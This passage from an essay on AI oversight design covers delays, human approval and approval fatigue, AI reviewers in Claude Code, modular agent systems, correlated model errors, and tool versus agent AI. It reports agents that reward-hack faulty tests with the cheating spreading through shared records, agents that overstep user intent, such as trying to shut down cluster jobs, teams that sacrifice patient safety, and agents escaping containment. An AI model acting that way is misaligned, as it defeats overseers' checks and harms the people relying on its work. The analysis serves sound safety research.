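A halt is useful partly because people can use it before they know what went wrong. Knight's staff didn't need to know which server was at fault to disconnect all eight. But stopping has to be safe too. An agent halted midway through a transfer may have taken money out of one account without adding it to the other. It may also have handed work to other agents that keep running, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want operators to track delegated tasks and have a procedure for restarting safely.

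A company can restore files an agent deleted if it kept them, but it can't make outsiders forget a leaked password, so a delay has to come before the password leaves the company. For deletions, a delay works better if the data disappear from view at once but stay in storage for two days, because users will complain within minutes and someone can put the data back. If the deletion instead waits silently in a queue for two days while everything works normally, nobody may notice until the data are gone.

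Delaying every action would also create a queue far too long for any team to read. With 200 agents each taking 6 actions a minute, a 15-minute delay would keep 18,000 actions waiting at any moment. An operator would do better to let harmless actions through and delay only the few that would be hard to undo.

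## Human approval before an AI system acts

An operator can require a person to approve a risky action instead of delaying it. If everyone is asleep, a delayed deletion still goes ahead when the delay ends, whereas one that needs approval waits until someone approves it.

Bianchi and colleagues suggested a confirmation screen to loosen the coupling between a language model and a car. The screen would display "Would you like to perform operation X?" before the car carried out an instruction from the model, such as to brake or steer.

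Human approval suits some operations better than others. An AI system driving a car can wait for approval before changing the destination. But at 100 km/h the car travels about 56 metres in the two seconds someone might need to read a confirmation screen and tap it, so requiring approval to brake for a pedestrian would be dangerous.

### A pause and a second opinion

Requiring human approval can add a pause and an independent judgement, but sometimes it adds only the pause. Bianchi and colleagues mention children who ordered toys through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, without their parents realising. If Alexa had asked the children to confirm, they would presumably have said yes, and the orders would have gone through a few seconds later without a second opinion.

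A person who taps "approve" without reading the request adds little oversight. Outsiders will struggle to notice, because the log shows a human approval whether or not the person read it.

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

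Someone reviewing an agent's request is in a similar position, because the agent has already chosen the action and often describes it too. A request to "remove unused test data" describes what the agent believes it is deleting, but the command may delete something else. The reviewer needs to see the actual command, what it will affect and whether anyone can undo it.

### How many requests can people review?

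Suppose an operator runs 40 agents and each requests approval three times an hour, for a total of 120 requests. If a careful review takes two minutes, one reviewer can handle 30 an hour, so keeping up would take four reviewers working without a break. Even four would fall behind in practice, because requests arrive in bunches and a team with no spare time can't catch up.

With three reviewers, the backlog grows by 30 requests an hour. After an eight-hour day, 240 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take 2 hours and 40 minutes to reach the front of the queue. If the agents stop work until they get an answer, the backlog will level off, but only because they have slowed to three-quarters of their normal pace. This loosens the coupling, but a manager would have good reason to object to the idle time.

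A single reviewer could answer all 120 requests without a backlog by giving each one 30 seconds. That makes the pause a quarter as long, and the reviewer may not be exercising any judgement at all, even though the lack of a backlog looks like success.

### Approval fatigue

The best figures on how people handle these requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

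A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse it when the question was bigger. (Some of them probably just disliked the plan.)

Anthropic had a research company test whether people notice dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on a coding task and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the prompt for one command with text describing a clearly dangerous one, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

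The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. That might explain why they caught so little at the start, but it less easily explains why they caught even less later. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since it was about to replace most of these approval prompts with an automated check. A lone reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request would get through 50 in 25 minutes.

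Many users also switch the prompts off. As of June 2026, 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some users kept the prompts but wrote exceptions so broad that almost any command could run without a prompt.

People give AI agents more control as they gain experience with them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%.

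The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that part of the first increase may reflect people changing a default setting they never liked. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, rather than simply ceasing to pay attention. That can work well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which disappeared in nine seconds.

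### Code review under a productivity target

Software companies have long had a form of approval. When a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, a colleague usually reviews it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

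The company reached its target after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

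Reviewers did more reviews than before, but most of the extra ones were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as if each person had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra reviews got whatever was left. The company measured success by the number of changes it merged, which did not capture this pattern.

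Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. This is the best evidence in the study that less human review did no great harm. The AI reviewers may have caught the problems that people would have caught, or the people who approved changes silently may never have caught many.

He and colleagues treat this result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that counting reversals misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems. A company can also fix a bad change without reversing it. Approval matters most for rare, severe failures, and two years at one company could easily include none. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

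Open-source AI projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. But that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for much of it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before programming agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

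### Sign-off rules at Amazon

Amazon has added reviews after failures that journalists linked to AI, though it disputes much of the reporting.

The Financial Times reported that an AI agent caused a December 2025 interruption to an Amazon cloud service that customers use to track their spending. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the resulting outages small but entirely foreseeable. Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was human error in configuring access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't said who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access for agents.

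The second dispute followed several outages of Amazon's shopping site in March, including a six-hour one that left customers unable to check out. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon told her it had no such requirement.

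Other reports describe a broader measure. According to NDTV, Treadwell wrote that temporary safety practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site, covering about 335 systems. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an internal note in which he also acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

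Amazon maintains that none of the March incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If this account is right, there was already a person between the AI and the live system, but this didn't prevent the incident because the engineer didn't independently judge the advice.

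A second engineer might have noticed that the wiki page was old. But senior sign-off requires senior people with time to review, and Amazon had cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs since October. A senior engineer may also know less about a particular system than the junior colleague who works on it every day, which is a small version of Perrow's dilemma over central and local control. Amazon also said that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have, a problem that more approval wouldn't fix.

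Three months later, Eric Brandwine, one of Amazon's own security executives, argued against relying on approval. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes his prediction that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions will start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency room staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

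Brandwine prefers what he calls end-to-end accountability. Each agent has its own identity, narrow permissions and automated checks, and the records show which person it was acting for. That person remains responsible for what the agent does, which gives people a reason to set agents up carefully. But assigning responsibility after a disaster doesn't undo it. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells AI agents, and that customers will run fewer of them if a person has to approve every step.

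Brandwine's view is compatible with Amazon's peer review rule if people request access to live systems only occasionally, because reviewing a few requests a day is very different from reviewing 120 an hour.

### Choosing what needs approval

An operator can ask people to approve everything, ask them to approve only the actions that could do serious or lasting harm, or give most of the reviewing to another AI model. For the 40 agents in the earlier example, the choices look like this:

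| Who reviews what | Work for people | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 120 requests an hour | More than four reviewers, frequent breaks, and agents that can wait |
| People review only high-stakes actions | 6 an hour, if 1 in 20 is high-stakes | A reliable way to pick out those actions |
| AI reviews most actions | The cases it passes on | An AI reviewer that doesn't repeat the agent's mistakes |

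Reviewing every request makes sense when requests are rare and each could do great harm. If a hospital's agent proposes three changes a day to the medication system, a pharmacist can examine each one. In routine programming, people asked to review every request will probably click approve out of habit, as Anthropic observed.

Reviewing only high-stakes actions gives people time to think. With six requests an hour, one reviewer could spend up to ten minutes on each. People's willingness to reject Claude's plans suggests that they may also take occasional requests more seriously. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are high-stakes.

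Some actions are easy to approve, such as reading a file or editing a document whose earlier versions are saved. But a command's effect often depends on its target. Deleting a test database is routine, but the same command run on the live database can put a company out of business. An agent might also write a harmless-looking file and then run it, so a rule that examines each step separately could miss the danger. Anthropic has its automated reviewer judge what a command will do, not just how it is worded.

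Users can also weaken the sorting of actions by stakes for the sake of convenience. In June 2026, about 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that automatically allowed programs such as Python to run. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so in practice these users had approved nearly everything in advance. A sensible operator would prevent individual users from making exceptions this broad. The operator should also treat an unfamiliar action as high-stakes until someone has classified it, just as air traffic control leaves a bigger gap around an aircraft of unknown weight.

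### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can examine each action much faster than a person. Anthropic introduced one in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and in August began making it the default for individual and team plans. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the current project without review, partly because developers can check and reverse the edits later. The reviewer, also a Claude model, checks most other actions.

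The automated check first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second step reviews the action using written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first step alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. At 120 harmless actions an hour, the first step alone would raise about ten false alarms an hour, and the two steps together would raise about one every two hours.

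The second step also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first step missed 6.6% of them, but the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepted more missed cases in order to interrupt people less.

In the experiment with paid testers, the AI reviewer did far better than the people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It has also stopped serious mistakes inside Anthropic. In one session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete jobs that were training models on hundreds of chips.

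Evidence from ordinary use also favors the AI reviewer over manual approval, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. Users chose which mode to work in, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs, and another AI model graded the sessions.

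The main worry about AI reviewers is that they may share the agent's blind spots. As one precaution, Anthropic showed the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's explanations couldn't sway the reviewer toward approval. Human reviewers could benefit from the same arrangement.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer doesn't stop both models from misunderstanding the user in the same way. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Reading too much into a request also leads agents to overstep, so this looks like a common-mode failure, though Anthropic did not report whether another developer's model would have caught these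 cases.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic reports that the testers refused only six commands that the AI reviewer had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the AI missed and about 15% of those it caught, which suggests that the commands the AI misses are also harder for people to spot.

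Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is sound only if reviewers examine each change, which is more likely when they see a few requests a day than when they see hundreds. An operator can test whether they do by occasionally planting a dangerous request that can't run and counting how often reviewers refuse it.

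## Splitting AI systems into modules

Splitting a system into modules might keep one team's error from spreading as far as it did at Amazon. A module is a part that the rest of the system can affect only through a narrow interface, where people can monitor what passes through.

A system with many parts isn't necessarily modular. If ten agents can all edit the same files, any of them can change what the others are working on, so in practice they form one module.

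Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its bills. One reads each invoice, another compares it with the company's orders, and a third makes the payment. If they send one another free text, an instruction that a fraudster hides in the small print of an invoice may reach the agent that makes the payment. If the first agent can pass on only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, the instruction can't get through. Mistakes still can, because the interface would accept $9,000 in place of $900. But someone investigating a wrong payment has to check only three fields instead of a long conversation.

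Fewer links also mean fewer possible interactions. If *n* agents can all message one another, the number of links is:

**links = n × (n − 1) / 2**

If every agent can talk to every other, nine agents have 36 links between them and 256 agents have 32,640. If one of the nine is a manager and the others can talk only to the manager, there are eight links.

### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Perrow favoured modular software partly because engineers can test each module separately. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the fullest proposal for building advanced AI in a similar way. Drexler called his proposal Comprehensive AI Services.

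Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services could do everything people would want from the kind of advanced AI many writers had imagined, a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. The collection could still do almost anything, because some of its services would develop new ones. If no service existed for a task, people could have the development services build and test one. The finished service would stay the same until its developers upgraded it, and it wouldn't need the ability to change itself.

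Drexler's main example was translation. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. It doesn't need money or a plan for next year to do this. Drexler concluded that a system can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow job. Some of the services he proposed would be agents, so his proposal differs from building only AI that answers questions or makes predictions.

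Drexler also thought developers could control a service without understanding its inner workings, because they decide what information, computing power and communication channels it gets. The idea is attractive for frontier AI because developers have such a limited understanding of how it works.

But Bianchi and colleagues also used translation to show what modern AI lost when one network replaced a series of steps that people could check. A modern translator still works as a module in a larger system, but nobody can catch an error partway through a translation. Drexler accepted that training a network on a whole task tends to produce a black box. He proposed keeping each box's task small and combining the boxes to get broad abilities.

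Developers have mostly built general models rather than separate modules. The same model can translate, write software and plan a project, so a company that builds five "services" today may be giving five sets of instructions to one network. The services then have different prompts and permissions but nearly the same underlying capabilities. Drexler argued that general agents would add little of value to a full set of services. The self-transforming agents he had in mind are more extreme than today's products, but demand for those products suggests he underestimated how much customers like handing over a whole job without dividing it up first.

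He did not think the plan was safe in itself, because services could help people build dangerous agents. He also wanted more research on when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent. Several research groups have since tested what happens when AI agents work together, but they used general agents rather than the specialised services he proposed.

### How cheating spreads through a shared record

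Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included one wrong test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid instructed them not to write code that merely produced the expected answer, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automated check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents who could see a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work.

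Cheating spread among the agents even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat there copied the behaviour. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the code itself demonstrates a method. A reviewer who rejects a cheat withholds the permission, but the method stays visible unless someone also removes the code from the record, which Vaid has not yet tested.

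A narrower connection removed most of the bad influence. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. No interface can prevent agents from thinking of the cheat themselves, as the 32% with an empty record did.

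Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks made of close-knit neighbourhoods and 34% in networks with random links. This difference is consistent with modular structure slowing the spread, but the experiment was too small to settle whether it does.

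Links between agents also carry warnings. When honest agents in these networks posted that the test was faulty, cheating stayed at 12%. Cutting every link would have stopped those warnings too, just as warnings failed to pass between the Ohio and Pennsylvania reactors.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the connections. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

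### Nobody in charge of the whole

Agents can also produce something unsafe without bad influence, even when each does its own module properly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same Claude model. In each team, a manager divided a programming job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

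One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of those patients, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if everyone else was discharged. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

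Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the programs written by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than those written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to write a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

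The researchers tried several remedies. This table gives the average change in the share of sepsis cases caught, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Compared with the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points |
| Group chat | +13 points (could be chance) |
| Written safety document | +15 points |
| One coder made safety lead | +26 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | +32 points |

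Having agents review one another's modules didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Unlike the reviewers, the safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job, but much less of it on the news job. These estimates are rough because another Claude model judged the behaviours from transcripts.

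A coding agent that stays inside its module is arguably doing what it should, and one that rewrites other agents' work on its own initiative can be dangerous. But whether the program misses sick patients depends on all eight modules together, so somebody has to look at all eight. This is a version of Perrow's dilemma over central and local control, and giving one agent some central control worked as a remedy.

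These teams were also less modular than they looked. The manager had only eight links to the coders, but all nine agents shared a workspace, so the coders could still affect one another through its files.

### Separate agents for separate people

Sometimes a system has many agents because many people use it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) created 77 scenarios in which people's agents had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared giving each person a separate agent to having a single coordinator serve everyone.

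The coordinator usually did better than the teams. When researchers' agents shared a budget too small for all their jobs, a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams that could exchange messages and 7% for teams that couldn't. Larger teams also had more agents that did nothing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

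Letting agents message each other directly did not always help. In the clinic, agents had to book an urgent patient in time and rebook anyone who lost an appointment. Opus 5 teams managed both in 81% of cases without direct messages and about 70% with them. Shared patient notes and the calendar were apparently enough for them to coordinate. With clearer instructions about when to book, the messaging teams reached 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

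Tests with group food and travel orders show how a small rule at an interface can help. One person would make a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The message almost always went to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed to the order before the message entered its context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout while any messages were unread. Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time with this rule, compared with 46% in reruns without it. Letting only a team leader check out barely helped, with a rate of 47%. The unread-message rule resembles the handoff rules in air traffic control.

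The comparison is slightly unfair to teams because the study measured how well each arrangement worked but not how far a serious failure would spread. A coordinator has everyone's requests in one place, which is convenient, but if it goes wrong, everyone is affected.

### When every module runs on the same model

One module can catch errors that another misses. Suppose two modules check payments, and each misses 1% of the bad ones. If their failures are independent, both will miss a given bad payment 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), or once in 10,000.

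Now suppose that a tenth of each module's failures come from a cause that defeats both of them, such as a misleading phrase that they misread in the same way. A common-mode failure like this changes the sum:

**both fail = (0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 1%)² ≈ 0.108%**

That is about once in 930, nearly eleven times as often. The shared cause contributes 0.1% and coincidence 0.008%. Adding a third module of the same kind would lower the total only to about 0.100%, because the shared cause would make that module fail too. Cutting shared causes from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would lower the total to about 0.02% with just two modules. Engineers therefore gain much more from making backups different than from adding more of them.

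Copies of one model may share far more than a tenth of their failures. Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than a buyer would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed answers from more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

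Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer over 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

These percentages can't go directly into the formula above, because they describe only cases in which both models failed. They matter most when one model checks another. If the checker would have made the same mistake, it will probably mark the answer correct. In the study, models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but if greater accuracy does make models' errors more similar, better models won't solve the problem.

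Identical agents can also get in one another's way, even when testing one agent alone would reveal no mistake. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running the Sol model completed 5.1 jobs on average when all nine agents received the same number in their prompts, and 7.25 when each received a different number. The overall balance of requests hardly changed, but agents in the same group made the same choice less often. The numbers made no difference for Haiku, another of the models tested.

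### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, many airlines, hospitals and banks lost the use of their computers at the same time because they all used security software from CrowdStrike, which had sent out a faulty update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many that ran critical services, and airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights.

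The cause was a mismatch at an interface. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update required the software to examine a 21st piece of information, but the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had a tool for checking updates before release, but it was also designed as if the software supplied 21. Earlier tests and updates had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software had never had to read it.

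So the checking tool, though a backup, relied on the same wrong assumption as the thing it checked. The failure reached so many organisations because the update went to all of them at once. CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But its rapid updates, which let the software recognise new kinds of attack, skipped those stages.

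Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Schneier on Security) that releasing the update incrementally would have avoided a major failure. They suggest starting with 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Starting with 1% might have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for such updates. Staged releases make some customers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

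A company that serves one AI model to thousands of businesses is in CrowdStrike's position. If it changes the model for everyone overnight, every module that depends on the model changes too, even if the businesses have carefully separated their own systems.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

Separation can also cause an accident. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military investigations. New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* says the fighter pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, although controllers in a radar aircraft were there to keep track of everyone.

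The Army and Air Force units mostly ran their own flights. The day's flight orders had no details of the helicopter mission, so the controller didn't mention it to the fighter pilots, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*. The helicopters were also on a different radio frequency and using the wrong identification code for the area.

Snook's *Friendly Fire* calls the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization" and attributes it to "practical drift", defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adjusts the rules to suit its own work. This does no harm while the units seldom meet, so nobody notices that their habits no longer match. When they do meet, each assumes the others are still following the original rules.

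This case challenges the view that looser coupling is always safer. The units knew little about each other, but they were tightly coupled once they met, because a missile leaves no time to sort out a misunderstanding about radio codes. Leveson, Allen and Storey also analysed the shootdown, to test a theory that blames accidents on inadequate control at every level of an organisation. On that theory, more separation would hardly have helped.

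AI modules could drift in the same way. One team might start marking invoices "approved" after a quick automated check, while another team's payment agent still treats the word as proof that a person has checked the invoice. Both modules would pass their own tests, so the company would find the problem only by testing them together, and would have to repeat that test whenever either team changed its module.

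### When splitting makes a system simpler

Splitting works best when the modules need to exchange little information. Paying an invoice, for example, divides easily into steps that exchange a few numbers. The sepsis program divided easily into eight pieces of code, but the decision about how many patients to treat didn't belong to any of them. A company that splits such a job needs someone who tests the finished system and has the authority to change any part of it.

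The interface also has to be the only connection between modules. A shared folder, a common record of past work, a single underlying model or an automatic update can each reconnect modules that looked separate in the design. Designers should list these connections first, since they are the ones most likely to be left out.

Finally, each module should be able to do less than the whole system could. In the invoice example, only the payment module needs access to the bank, and it doesn't need to be an AI agent. An ordinary program could reject any payment to an unknown supplier or above $5,000. No wording on an invoice could make it break that rule, and it wouldn't misread a sentence the way the other two modules might. If the company instead used a general agent with full permissions for each of the three steps, it would have three copies of the part it understands least and two new interfaces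 to maintain.

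## AI systems that answer or predict but do not act

The payment program in the invoice example is safe largely because it only checks a supplier and an amount, and pursues no goal. Some researchers would apply the same principle to the most capable models by building AI that only answers questions or makes predictions, instead of putting safeguards around AI that pursues goals through actions. This simplifies the system by removing the source of danger, as a chemical plant does when it switches to a process that doesn't need a poisonous ingredient.

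### Degrees of agency

An AI system can have more or less agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of agents as systems that can take complex, consequential actions towards goals in many areas with little outside control. LawZero, a Canadian non-profit trying to build highly capable AI without agency, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It hopes to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

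For a designer, it helps to divide agency slightly differently:

| | Little agency | Much agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Gives the most accurate answer, whatever follows from it | Chooses outputs for what they will bring about |
| Autonomy | A person starts each step | Decides its own next step for hours |
| Reach | Returns text to one user | Controls accounts, machines or other agents |
| Persistence | Starts afresh with each question | Keeps a memory and a plan across tasks |

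Sandboxes limit an agent's reach, human approval limits its autonomy, and clearing its memory between tasks limits its persistence. Its goals are harder to limit because they come from training, and developers can't reliably identify them by inspecting the trained network.

A company can take a model that its developer trained as an agent and connect it only to a chat window. The model then has little access to other systems, but someone can restore that access by changing a setting, as happened by mistake in Irregular's security exercises. Even through a chat window, the model may choose its words for their effect on the reader, for example by flattering them. A model trained without goals would be difficult to make, but it would not have this tendency, and giving it tools would not by itself make it an agent.

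### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky made an early case for non-agentic AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessing a charity that hoped to build a superintelligent agent with goals friendly to humanity. He put the chance that such an agent would lead to disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

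He proposed a tool instead. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some result and then takes it. A tool makes the same calculation but shows a person the best action, its likely effects and the alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. *Tools versus agents*, a post from the debate that followed, gives the example of a system asked how to prevent human suffering. The system might suggest curing all diseases, but it might also suggest killing everyone, so it matters a great deal whether it acts on its plans or only lists them.

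Some critics thought a tool would need to act in order to gather data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend what else people should collect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, had argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to search for an answer. Karnofsky thought ordinary software was a counterexample, since it can search a huge number of options and just print the result. Yudkowsky was unconvinced and classed the proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

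Karnofsky assumed that programmers could separate calculating from acting in the code. That works for Google Maps, but developers train a frontier model as a whole. They can leave out its tools but can't find and delete whatever part of the network weighs consequences. If training has led the model to choose answers for their effects, the summary it shows people may be slanted.

### Scientist AI

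Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to solve this problem through training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" made up of one model that generates explanations of the world and another that answers questions with probabilities. Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build it. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened his interest in why agents misbehave. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he notes that agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them.

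In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace unwanted goals to two features of current training. Models learn to imitate human writing, which expresses drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward them for answers that people like.

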